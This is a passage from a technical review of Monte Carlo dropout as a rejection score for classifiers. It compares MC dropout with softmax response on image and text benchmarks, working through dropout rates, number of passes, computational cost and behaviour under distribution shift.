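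*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* compares two networks with the same architecture and data but different dropout rates. Both converged after about 500 rounds of training and showed no overfitting up to 10,000, but maps of their uncertainty over the input space were highly inconsistent. The maps also changed with the length of training and the size of the network. The validation loss therefore gives little help in choosing a dropout rate. However, the maps show the size of the uncertainty, which can change a great deal without changing how it ranks the test inputs.

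### Dropout in networks trained without it

Many published networks contain no dropout, and retraining them takes a lot of computation. Adding dropout after training breaks the Bayesian derivation, for the reasons given in an earlier section, and can also make the predictions much worse. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that the error of such a network rises quickly with the dropout rate because its weights were not trained with units missing. At very low rates the predictions stay accurate, but their spread is too small to match the size of the errors. The range of usable rates may therefore be narrow.

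Their remedy, for regression, is to multiply every variance by one constant, the average ratio of squared error to variance on held-out data. The dropout rate can then stay low, which protects accuracy, because the constant corrects the size of the uncertainty. On eight small regression datasets and five crowd-counting benchmarks, they found the rescaled method competitive with dropout used in training. A selective classifier can use the low rate without the constant, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the ranking.

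Higher dropout rates clearly did harm in the experiments of Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024, *Rate-In*). They added dropout after each residual block (a group of layers with a shortcut around it) in ResNet-18 networks already trained on three sets of medical images. The sets showed kidney cells, colon tissue and blood cells, with eight or nine classes each. Using 30 passes, they measured accuracy and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. This area is the accuracy on answered inputs averaged over all rejection rates, or 1 minus AURC.

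Zeevi and colleagues also propose a remedy, Rate-In, which picks a separate rate for every layer and every input. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. Apply dropout to the layer at the current rate.
2. Estimate how much information the layer's output still carries about the input. The measure is mutual information between the two, a different quantity from the rejection score of the same name.
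3. Lower the rate if the loss of information exceeds a target, and raise it if the loss falls short.
4. Repeat until the loss is within 0.01 of the target, or for at most 30 rounds.

This needs no labels. Each comparison paired a constant rate with an equal target loss, such as 0.2 with 20%. Each cell below gives the accuracy, with the area in brackets.

| Images | No dropout | Constant, 0.05 | Rate-In, 0.05 | Constant, 0.20 | Rate-In, 0.20 |
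|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cells | 0.68 | 0.53 (0.67) | 0.68 (0.84) | 0.09 (0.25) | 0.48 (0.59) |
| Colon tissue | 0.90 | 0.87 (0.96) | 0.90 (0.98) | 0.41 (0.56) | 0.75 (0.91) |
| Blood cells | 0.97 | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.96 (0.99) | 0.58 (0.75) | 0.82 (0.92) |

With a constant rate of 0.2, the kidney classifier did worse than guessing among eight classes. Even at 0.05 it lost 15 points of accuracy, and its area was 0.17 below Rate-In's. Part of that gap comes from the extra errors. A perfect ranking of a large test set with error rate $e$ has an AURC of $e + (1-e)\ln(1-e)$, so the best possible area ($1 - \text{AURC}$) is 0.94 at 68% accuracy and 0.87 at 53%. The lost accuracy accounts for about 0.08 of the gap, and the remaining 0.09 comes from worse ranking.

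The main results include the untouched network's accuracy but not the area for its softmax response, the comparison that matters most for rejection. In every row, both methods did best, or tied for best, at the lowest dropout rate. As the rate approaches zero, the averaged probability approaches the softmax response, so the best setting may simply be an ordinary pass without dropout. Finding the rates took up to 0.7 seconds per image, before any of the 30 passes.

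Zeevi and colleagues repeated the test on corrupted images. Rate-In again kept more accuracy than constant dropout, but it did not help when the network was mostly wrong. On blood-cell images with simulated air bubbles, the network without dropout was right only 18% of the time. At the 0.05 setting, the area was 0.17 for Rate-In and 0.20 for constant dropout, about what rejecting images at random would give.

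Which layers can tolerate dropout depends on the architecture. In a U-Net, a network that outlines organs in medical scans by compressing the image and then expanding it again, the expanding layers lost about 40% of their information as the dropout rate rose from 0.05 to 0.2, while the compressing layers were more stable. In three networks trained on ImageNet, the early layers lost about half their information at rates between 0.05 and 0.15. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest confining dropout to the inner layers when a network's outputs vary widely in size, to limit the scaling effect described earlier. This conflicts with sampling only the last layer, which takes the least computation.

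### Learned and searched rates

The usual way to choose a rate is a grid search, which trains one network for each candidate and becomes prohibitive for large models, especially with a separate rate per layer. *Concrete Dropout* replaces the search with gradient descent. The obstacle is that a unit is either on or off, so a tiny change in $p$ usually changes nothing in a given pass and gives training no direction in which to move. The solution is to replace the switch with a number between 0 and 1,

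$$\tilde z = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $t$ is a small constant called the temperature. The network multiplies the unit's output by $1 - \tilde z$. With $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.1$, a draw of $u = 0.5$ gives a $\tilde z$ of about one millionth, and the unit stays on. A draw of 0.9 gives 0.9997, which switches it off. The changeover is at $u = 0.8$, so the unit is off about a fifth of the time, as it should be. Since $\tilde z$ changes smoothly with $p$, training can adjust the rate together with the weights.

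If training used only the classification loss, the dropout rate $p$ would tend towards zero, because noise makes the training labels harder to fit. The variational objective also penalises divergence from the prior. *Deep Bayesian Self-Training* (2018) explains that part of this penalty depends only on $p$ and falls as the entropy of the on-off switch rises, so it is lowest at $p = 0.5$. Training divides this term by the number of examples, so the pull towards 0.5 weakens as the dataset grows. That fits the earlier result that learned rates fell with more data.

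*Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications* (2021) used a method that learns a dropout rate for each convolutional layer. The starting rate seems not to matter, since random starting rates between 0 and 0.5 led to the same learned rates. Learning the rates spares the user an arbitrary choice, but it does not optimize them for rejection. The rate that best fits the variational objective may not be the one that best separates errors from correct predictions.

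Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, aimed more directly at errors. They used three general-purpose search algorithms to choose the dropout rate and other settings, such as the size of the hidden layers, with a loss that includes predictive entropy. They measured uncertainty accuracy, the share of predictions that are either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. A threshold on the entropy separates certain predictions from uncertain ones. On the noisiest version of an artificial dataset of two concentric circles, one search raised uncertainty accuracy from 73.5% to 85.5%, while accuracy stayed at 92.5%. They report that accuracy and uncertainty accuracy rose by 2–3% on average across all their datasets, which also included heart scans and photographs of cats and dogs.

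This gain may be weak evidence of better ranking. Uncertainty accuracy depends on the threshold, and a search that lowers the entropy of all predictions will move many correct ones from "uncertain" to "certain" without changing their order. Something like this happened on the circles, where average entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.23 for correct predictions and from 0.59 to 0.49 for wrong ones. The gap between the two groups grew a little, so the ranking may have improved as well. The loss as printed adds the entropy of every pass, whether the prediction is right or wrong, which would explain why both averages fell. The accuracies also move in steps of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of 200 points with only about 15 errors.

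### How many passes

Each pass is a random draw, so the averaged probability has a sampling error. If a probability varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over $T$ passes has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{T}$, and halving it takes four times as many passes. Take two inputs whose averaged probabilities would be 0.80 and 0.77 after infinitely many passes:

| Passes $T$ | Standard error of each average | Chance that the two inputs swap places |
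|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 37% |
| 30 | 0.037 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | under 0.1% |

These swaps do little harm. If the probabilities are right, the two inputs have error rates of 20% and 23%, so accepting the wrong one adds 0.03 expected errors. Inputs that differ more are much less likely to swap, and confident predictions usually vary little between passes, so the noise mainly reorders uncertain inputs with similar scores.

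Scores that use only the spread are noisier. If the outputs are normally distributed, the relative error of a variance estimated from $T$ passes is about $\sqrt{2/(T-1)}$, or 26% with 30 passes. A ranking by variance can still be reliable if the variances differ by factors of ten or more.

A small $T$ also introduces systematic errors. To second order, mutual information is a weighted sum of the class variances, and a variance computed around the sample's own mean is on average $1 - 1/T$ times its true value. The estimated mutual information is therefore about half its true value with two passes, 90% with ten and 97% with thirty. This bias doesn't change the ranking if every input gets the same number of passes. Predictive entropy is too low by about $I/T$, where $I$ is the mutual information. This error differs between inputs but is tiny at the usual values of $T$, for example 0.003 at 30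 passes for an input with a mutual information of 0.1.

The largest averaged probability is biased in the other direction. For a truly ambiguous input with two classes and a standard deviation of 0.2 across passes, each class's average after 30 passes will land slightly to one side of 0.5. The system reports the higher average, so the expected score is 0.53 rather than 0.5.

The available experiments agree that most of the benefit comes early. Grefsrud and colleagues used 200 passes and saw no significant change with 50 or 500. They were measuring probabilities and uncertainties on their artificial data, not rejection. Holm and colleagues recorded the F1 score of the averaged prediction on 20 Newsgroups, a set of news articles in 20 classes:

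| Passes | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.821 | 0.862 | 0.854 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.857 |

A single stochastic pass is clearly worse than multiple passes. From ten passes on, the scores vary within 0.01 and show no trend. The ordinary pass of the same network scored 0.858, so a thousand passes only recovered the accuracy lost to dropout. Holm and colleagues used 50 passes for their main experiments, although ten would have done as well by this measure.

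Sampling error also makes scores vary between runs. The same photograph can score 0.81 in one run and 0.79 in the next, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept it only the first time. Reusing one fixed set of $T$ masks for every input removes this variation and makes the system equivalent to a fixed collection of $T$ thinned networks.

### What the passes cost

Running $T$ full passes takes $T$ times the computation of one. A graphics card can process the copies of an input in parallel, which shortens the wait, but the total computation is the same and uses capacity that could serve other inputs.

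The bill is much smaller if dropout acts only near the end of the network. Every pass then does identical work up to the first active dropout layer, so the system can compute that part once, store the result and repeat only the rest. If the repeated part, the head, takes a share $h$ of the computation, the total in units of one ordinary pass is

$$\text{cost} = (1 - h) + T h.$$

If only the head is rerun for each sample, 50 samples take as much computation as 1.98 full passes when the head accounts for 2% of the network's computation, and 5.9 when it accounts for 10%. In an image network such as ResNet-18 with ten classes, the last layer maps 512 features to 10 classes, which takes 5,120 of the several hundred million multiplications per image. A thousand samples of that layer would add only about one percent.

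Caching reduces computation, but it also changes what the method measures. The passes differ only in how the last layers use a fixed set of features, so their variation doesn't measure uncertainty about the features themselves. If the body of the network has mapped a hairless cat to the features of a dog, every pass uses those wrong features.

### Softmax response against cached dropout on text

Holm and colleagues tested whether the cached version is useful enough to justify even its reduced computation. They used five datasets of English text: 20 Newsgroups, star ratings for about 270,000 Amazon reviews of sports products, positive and negative film reviews from IMDb, short sentences labelled by sentiment (SST-2), and Wikipedia passages that do or don't need a citation. One classifier was a small convolutional network on GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers.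 The other was a similar network on BERT, a language model whose representation of a word depends on the surrounding sentence.

They computed the averaged probabilities and the vote entropy from 50 samples of the last layer at a dropout rate of 0.5, and compared them with the softmax output of one ordinary pass. They then removed the least certain 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the test inputs and evaluated the model on the rest. The table gives macro F1 (accuracy for Amazon), first for the ordinary pass on all inputs and then after removing 40%.

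| Dataset | Network | All inputs | Averaged probability | Vote entropy | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | BERT | 0.858 | 0.949 | 0.970 | 0.974 |
| 20 Newsgroups | GloVe | 0.796 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| Amazon | BERT | 0.747 | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| Amazon | GloVe | 0.698 | 0.821 | 0.810 | 0.836 |
| IMDb | BERT | 0.936 | 0.993 | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| IMDb | GloVe | 0.882 | 0.973 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
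| SST-2 | BERT | 0.744 | 0.843 | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| SST-2 | GloVe | 0.744 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| Wikipedia | BERT | 0.923 | 0.988 | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| Wikipedia | GloVe | 0.854 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.939 |

In four of the ten rows, one of the two dropout scores beat softmax response, by at most 0.002. Softmax response was better in the other six, by 0.016 and 0.015 on the Amazon reviews and by 0.004 or less elsewhere. On 20 Newsgroups with BERT, softmax response was better at every removal rate. Differences of 0.002 amount to a handful of articles and don't favour either method, so the dropout samples added essentially nothing to the ranking on these data.

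The ties described earlier limit vote entropy. For IMDb with BERT, its F1 rose to 0.979 when the least certain 20% of reviews were rejected and then stayed there, because all reviews without split votes are tied at zero. With the other scores, F1 kept rising to 0.993 or more.

The weak result for the averaged probability on 20 Newsgroups is harder to explain, since vote entropy uses less information from the same samples. Holm and colleagues define the averaged probability as a list of class probabilities, not a single number, so some of the gap may come from how they turned the list into a ranking.

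Holm and colleagues also compared calibration on the BERT networks, and softmax had the lower calibration error on every dataset except Amazon. When they added random noise to the BERT representations of the news articles, softmax became far more overconfident than MC dropout. They conclude that MC dropout may be worth the extra computation where accuracy is low or mistakes are serious. However, the noise test measured only calibration, and a badly overconfident network can still give its errors lower confidence than its correct predictions. Holm and colleagues acknowledge that dropout throughout the network might have done better than the cached version.

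Their headline figure for speed is that softmax is about ten times faster. The measured times for the forward passes differ by more than that:

| Dataset | 50 samples (seconds) | Ordinary pass (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4.91 | 0.407 | 12 |
| IMDb | 1.39 | 0.039 | 36 |
| Wikipedia | 1.11 | 0.015 | 75 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.09 | 0.013 | 84 |
| SST-2 | 1.01 | 0.004 | 272 |

These ratios probably overstate the difference in a working system. The times presumably cover only the layers after BERT, because BERT could not process the roughly 4,000 articles in the 20 Newsgroups test set in 0.013 seconds on the Tesla K80 graphics card used for the experiments. If BERT took 20 seconds for those articles, the extra second for sampling would lengthen the job by about 5%. Computing the score can take longer than the passes. Averaging the probabilities took a few thousandths of a second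 at most, while counting votes and computing their entropy took 12 seconds on 20 Newsgroups and 216 on IMDb, more than 150 times as long as the IMDb passes. An efficient implementation would presumably remove most of that delay.

### Cheaper ways to approximate the passes

Gal and Ghahramani noted that the ordinary pass approximates MC dropout. Softmax response therefore estimates the same quantity as the averaged probability and leaves out only the effect of the spread across passes.

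If dropout acts only before the last layer, one pass is enough to include the spread too. For two classes, the mean $m$ of the gap between the raw outputs is the ordinary output, and its variance is $s^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2$, which takes a single extra sum. A formula by David MacKay from 1992 then approximates the averaged probability:

$$\bar p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

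For the photograph whose gap of 3 comes from two units, $s^2$ is 5 at a dropout rate of 0.5, and the formula gives 0.851. The exact average over the four masks is 0.840, and the ordinary pass gives 0.953. The formula assumes that the gap has a bell-shaped spread across masks, so it should be more accurate when many units contribute. Grefsrud and colleagues compared it with 1,000 random samples for a different model, a Gaussian process, and found differences below 0.01. With this shortcut, last-layer dropout takes hardly more computation than softmax response, so the choice between them depends only on whether dropout ranks errors better.

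Distillation moves the repeated passes from testing to training. A second network, the student, learns to reproduce the averaged probabilities of the sampled network and then needs only one pass per input. Producing the targets for 50,000 training images with 30 passes each takes 1.5 million passes. The student saves 29 passes on each later input, so it makes up for these after about 52,000 inputs, not counting its own training. Dropout passes mostly agree on images the network was trained on, so the student sees few cases of the disagreement it has to learn, unless its developers add other images, which need no labels.

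A cascade reduces computation by running one ordinary pass on every input and sampling only the doubtful ones. If 10% of inputs fall below a chosen softmax response and get 30 dropout passes each, the average is four passes per input. But the cascade never samples confident predictions, so it can't catch wrong predictions with a high softmax response. These are the errors that justify using MC dropout, because it might catch them and softmax response cannot.

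Stopping early avoids this problem because every input gets at least a few passes. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the first ten passes for an input average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.016, so the average is more than nine standard errors above the threshold and further passes would almost certainly not change the decision. An input whose average is 0.82 would need more passes. Because the number of passes $T$ then varies between inputs, a system that uses mutual information should multiply each value by $T/(T-1)$. Otherwise inputs with fewer passes would look more certain than they are.

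## Catching errors in image classifiers

The most efficient versions of MC dropout take little more computation than one ordinary pass, so the remaining question is whether they rank errors better than softmax response. On images, published results range from much worse to clearly better. Much of this spread arises because studies compute different scores from the dropout passes, and because averaging the passes often changes the classifier's predictions as well as the ranking of its errors.

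### Dropout variance on CIFAR and ImageNet

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They compared two rejection scores, softmax response and dropout variance. For dropout variance, they ran each image through the network several times with dropout in the last fully connected layer and took the variance of the top class's output. They applied both scores to the trained network's predictions, so both had to rank the same set of errors.

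Softmax response and dropout variance had nearly identical risk-coverage curves on both CIFAR datasets, but softmax response was much better on ImageNet. When the system answered 60% of the images, it got 10% of those wrong with softmax response and more than 20% with dropout variance. Softmax response was also better on the top-5 task, where a prediction counts as right if the true class is among the network's five most likely.

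A standard VGG-16 misclassifies roughly 28 of every 100 ImageNet images. Rejecting 40 of the 100 by softmax response catches about 22 of those errors and leaves about 6 among the 60 images the system answers. Rejecting 40 by dropout variance catches fewer than 16 and leaves more than 12. Rejecting 40 at random would catch about 11.

The variance score's weakness with many classes probably explains much of this. CIFAR-100 has enough classes for the same weakness to appear, but networks that fit their training images closely tend to give high top probabilities, which would hide the problem.

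Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, also found dropout variance slightly worse than softmax response. Neither result rules out dropout sampling itself, because a different score computed from the same forward passes might have done better.

### Predictive entropy on eleven ImageNet networks

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, measured how well confidence scores rank the errors of 523 published ImageNet classifiers. They used softmax response for all of them and tested MC dropout on eleven: three MobileNets (small networks designed for phones) and eight versions of VGG. The dropout score was the predictive entropy computed from 30 passes.

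Failure AUROC fell on all eleven networks, by 1.7 points on average (on a scale where 100 is perfect). The drops ranged from 0.74 points on the large MobileNetV3 to 2.25 on VGG-11 without batch normalisation. Accuracy also fell on every network, but by at most 0.22 points, so nearly all of the harm was to the ranking. For VGG-16 with batch normalisation, the chance that a wrong prediction outranked a correct one rose from 13.2% to 15.0%.

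This experiment changed two things at once, because it replaced one pass with 30 and the largest probability with entropy. Galil and colleagues did not test either change alone. Jaeger and colleagues provide the missing combinations for a different network, a VGG-13 trained with dropout on CIFAR-100. The failure AUROCs were:

| Score | One ordinary pass | 50 stochastic passes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 87.3 | 87.5 |
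| Predictive entropy | 87.4 | 85.6 |

(The first figure comes from their separate rounding experiment, which appears to use the same networks, since the accuracy matches.) Neither change did harm alone, but together they lowered failure AUROC by almost two points, close to the drop on ImageNet. The ImageNet networks might therefore have lost much less if scored by the largest averaged probability, though a result on 100 classes may not hold for 1,000.

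Entropy's sensitivity to the less likely classes may explain why combining it with Monte Carlo dropout does harm. A confident network gives these classes little probability in an ordinary pass. Averaging over many dropout passes gives them more, so entropy can reorder the predictions more.

Temperature scaling, which takes less computation than Monte Carlo dropout, divides the raw outputs by a constant. Galil and colleagues fitted this constant for each network on 5,000 held-out images. Scaling raised the failure AUROC of most networks, particularly those whose fitted constant was below 1, but lowered it for some. This qualifies the earlier result by Rabanser and Papernot that recalibration barely changes the order of the scores.

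Temperature scaling needs no additional forward passes, and it can change the order of images ranked by softmax response when there are more than two classes. Suppose the top class leads one rival by 2 in the raw outputs for one image, and for another image it leads ten rivals by 4 each. The softmax responses are 0.88 and 0.85. Dividing the outputs by a temperature of 0.5 doubles the leads, and the responses become 0.982 and 0.997, which reverses the order.

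### Six datasets and 50 passes

The broadest test of dropout scores on images is FD-Shifts, the benchmark that Jaeger and colleagues built to compare scores from separate research fields. It covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and four other image collections:

- iWildCam contains animals photographed by automatic cameras.
- BREEDS contains ImageNet photographs grouped into 13 broad classes.
- CAMELYON contains images of tissue, with or without tumour.
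- SVHN contains photographed house numbers.

The convolutional networks were ResNet-50 for iWildCam, BREEDS and CAMELYON; VGG-13 for the CIFAR datasets; and a small network for SVHN. Each dropout score was computed from 50 forward passes. Most results are averages over five training runs, but CAMELYON had ten runs and BREEDS had two. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 on test images from the same source as the training images.

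| Score | iWildCam | BREEDS | CAMELYON | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Largest averaged probability | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| Predictive entropy | 53.5 | 7.89 | 6.93 | 72.4 | 5.43 | 4.82 |
| Expected entropy | 54.1 | 7.94 | 6.94 | 72.5 | 5.49 | 4.85 |
| Mutual information | 53.5 | 8.19 | 7.40 | 76.9 | 5.71 | 4.91 |

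The largest averaged probability beat softmax response on all six datasets, by 2% on SVHN and 31% on CAMELYON. As decision theory predicts for a score of total uncertainty, it was also the best dropout score on every dataset, though it tied with predictive entropy on CAMELYON. Mutual information beat softmax response on only two datasets and was the worst score of all on CIFAR-100.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature outperforms a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. One of their two softmax baselines is the largest averaged probability from MC dropout, which was usually the stronger of the two with the convolutional networks, so their conclusion is not evidence against MC dropout.

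### A better classifier or a better ranking

AURC combines the number of errors, which accuracy measures, with their ranking, which failure AUROC measures. The next table compares softmax response with the largest averaged probability. Its last two columns show AUGRC multiplied by 1,000, calculated from accuracy and failure AUROC with Traub and colleagues' formula.

| Dataset | Accuracy, 1 pass | Accuracy, 50 passes | Failure AUROC, 1 pass | Failure AUROC, 50 passes | AUGRC, 1 pass | AUGRC, 50 passes |
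|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 76.2 | 77.4 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 48.1 | 42.7 |
| BREEDS | 92.7 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| CAMELYON | 94.0 | 95.2 | 89.2 | 90.6 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 54.6 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| SVHN | 96.1 | 96.1 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The larger gains in AUGRC came mostly from higher accuracy. On iWildCam, raising accuracy from 76.2% to 77.4% with failure AUROC unchanged would have lowered AUGRC by 3.5, out of a total drop of 5.4. Accuracy accounts for 1.8 of 2.4 on CAMELYON and 1.2 of 1.4 on CIFAR-100. On these datasets, averaging 50 passes acts mainly as a small ensemble that makes fewer mistakes. Ranking also improved, but only by 0.1 to 1.4 points of failure AUROC. On BREEDS and SVHN, AUGRC did not change.

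The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. MC dropout needs a network trained with dropout, but softmax response does not. Jaeger and colleagues therefore used validation data to choose whether to train the softmax network with dropout, and on three datasets training without it worked better. Their rounding experiment reports softmax response for what appear to be the dropout-trained versions of those networks, so MC dropout can be compared with softmax response both with and without dropout training. Each cell gives AURC times 1,000, with accuracy in brackets.

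| Training and passes | iWildCam | BREEDS | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without dropout, one pass | 62.3 (76.2%) | 8.19 (92.7%) | 70.2 (75.1%) |
| With dropout, one pass | 69.0 (76.0%) | 12.8 (90.7%) | 77.4 (73.3%) |
| With dropout, 50 passes | 52.6 (77.4%) | 7.79 (92.4%) | 67.0 (75.5%) |

In a comparison of the last two rows, the extra passes would appear to give a 39% reduction on BREEDS, but the reduction is only 5% relative to the network trained without dropout. On CIFAR-100, the reductions are 13% and 5%. Someone who already has a dropout network may gain a lot from the extra passes, but someone free to train a new network could get much of the same benefit by training it without dropout.

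Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, may explain why the ordinary pass does poorly in the middle row. During training, the batch normalisation layers store a variance that includes the noise from dropout. An ordinary pass has no dropout noise, so the stored variance is too large for the layers' inputs. Stochastic passes keep the noise, so their inputs match the stored variance.

### Whether accuracy should count

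Jaeger et al. and Galil et al. disagree about how to handle a change in accuracy. Jaeger et al. prefer AURC to failure AUROC because a method can raise its failure AUROC by making more errors that are easy to detect. Their example is ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate the probability of the true class. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better failure AUROC than the largest averaged probability (88.9 against 87.5) but a worse AURC (72.7 against 67.0), because its classifier made more errors.

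Galil and colleagues object to AURC because accuracy can hide a poor ranking. In their example, model A predicts stock movements with 95% accuracy and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor can follow B's confident predictions without losing, while every prediction from A has a 5% risk of being wrong. Yet A has the better AURC, at 0.05 compared with about 0.23 for B.

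Galil and colleagues found a similar reversal between real networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer. But the transformer exceeds 95% accuracy on answered images at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL never reaches 95% at any coverage. They also respond to the criticism that failure AUROC rewards inaccurate classifiers, reporting a rank correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and failure AUROC across their 523 networks.

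Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. Someone choosing a whole system should count the errors that averaging prevents, but a test of whether dropout measures uncertainty should hold the predictions fixed. Geifman and El-Yaniv held them fixed but tested only the variance. For a system with a required error rate, the most direct comparison is the coverage each method allows at that rate, which can rank the methods differently from either summary measure.

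### Images that differ from the training data

FD-Shifts also includes test images that belong to known classes but look different from the training images. Some are from unfamiliar subclasses, such as a breed absent from the training data. Others are from new camera locations or clinical sites. For the CIFAR datasets, the benchmark also includes images altered by 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each.

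With convolutional networks, the largest averaged probability still usually did modestly better than softmax response. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it lowered AURC (times 1,000) from 93.0 to 81.4, again mainly because accuracy rose, from 72.8% to 75.0%. Failure AUROC only moved from 86.5 to 86.6. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AURC fell from 289 to 269. On CAMELYON tissue images from new sites, however, MC dropout raised AURC from 143 to 151 and slightly lowered both accuracy and failure AUROC.

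The vision transformers behaved differently. Jaeger and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet and adjusted it to each dataset, with a dropout rate of 0.1 where they used dropout. On images from the training source, the largest averaged probability had a better AURC than softmax response on five of the six datasets. Under several shifts it was much worse:

| Shifted images | AURC × 1,000, 1 pass | AURC × 1,000, 50 passes | Accuracy, 1 pass | Accuracy, 50 passes | Failure AUROC, 1 pass | Failure AUROC, 50 passes |
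|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMELYON, new sites | 62.5 | 304 | 83.4 | 60.5 | 78.6 | 64.4 |
| iWildCam, new locations | 70.6 | 145 | 74.0 | 59.7 | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 18.2 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 70.0 | 76.3 | 79.9 | 76.7 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 105 | 108 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 79.5 |

The MC dropout classifier was less accurate in every row, and much less accurate on CAMELYON and iWildCam. Ranking also became much worse on CAMELYON but hardly changed on iWildCam. In the last two rows, ranking improved, but the drop in accuracy outweighed the improvement.

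The learning rate may be responsible for part of this. Jaeger and colleagues chose it separately for each method, from a single run, by the lowest AURC on validation images from the training source, so performance on shifted images did not affect the choice. MC dropout's learning rate was three times that of softmax response on CAMELYON and iWildCam, and 33 times on CIFAR-10. The table therefore compares differently trained networks, and the collapse on CAMELYON is weak evidence about test-time sampling itself.

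On CIFAR-100, both methods trained with dropout at the same learning rate, so the remaining difference should come mainly from the number of passes. Accuracy on corrupted images was 77.0% with one pass and 72.6% with 50. Averaging therefore reduced the transformer's accuracy on shifted images, although it had helped VGG-13 on them.

For the same transformer on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images, the differences were small, and whether MC dropout helped depends on the measure. It lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 90.9% and raised failure AUROC from 90.3 to 91.2. AURC times 1,000 improved from 14.2 to 13.7, but AUGRC on the same scale, calculated from its formula, worsened from 11.0 to 11.4. Some of the improvement in failure AUROC may come from new errors that are easy to spot, the problem Jaeger and colleagues warned about.

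### Epistemic and aleatoric scores in practice

Jaeger and colleagues tested two predictions that follow from the usual interpretation of the scores. The first was that expected entropy should work best on images from the training source, where most errors come from ambiguity. This held up. With the convolutional networks, expected entropy had a lower AURC than mutual information on five of the six ordinary test sets. The second prediction, that mutual information should work best on images of unknown classes, where the network lacks knowledge, did not hold up.

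Expected entropy also did better than mutual information on unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues tested each type of network on 11 combinations of training data and unknown classes. Expected entropy ranked ahead in 18 of the 22 comparisons, mutual information ranked ahead in two, and two were ties. When a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 received photographs of house numbers, failure AUROC was 96.2 for expected entropy, 90.4 for mutual information, and 95.8 for softmax response, which uses one ordinary pass.

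A network can make similar, low-confidence predictions for an unfamiliar image in every dropout pass, so the results look the same as those for an ambiguous image. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in their experiments.

### Images of unknown classes

The best evidence for MC dropout on ImageNet concerns objects from classes the network wasn't trained on. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 classifiers on classes from ImageNet-21k, which contains the usual 1,000 classes and about 20,000 others. They removed classes that overlap with the known ones, such as "bear", which overlaps with the known class "brown bear".

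The benchmark grades the unknown classes by difficulty for each network and score:

1. Take 200 images of each unknown class, and set 50 aside for testing.
2. Compute the average confidence that the score gives to the other 150. Higher confidence makes the class harder to detect.
3. Sort the classes by this average and form groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
4. Pick 11 groups, from the easiest to the hardest, and measure how often the score gives a known image a higher confidence than an unknown one.

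Some unknown classes are hard for every network to detect. The viceroy butterfly closely resembles the monarch, a known class, and all the networks classified more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. At the hardest level, detection was close to random guessing.

Galil and colleagues again ran 30 passes and used predictive entropy. This time MC dropout beat softmax response, most clearly on the easier groups. They also measured the entropy of one ordinary pass, a control missing from their study of ordinary errors. That entropy beat softmax response in most cases, and the 30 passes improved on it only slightly at most levels of difficulty, though a few networks gained or lost much more. Most of the apparent benefit of MC dropout therefore came from the entropy formula, which needs no sampling.

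Entropy is sensitive to the less likely classes. This may make it worse at catching ordinary errors, but it may help with unfamiliar objects, because a network shown one may spread some probability over dozens of classes.

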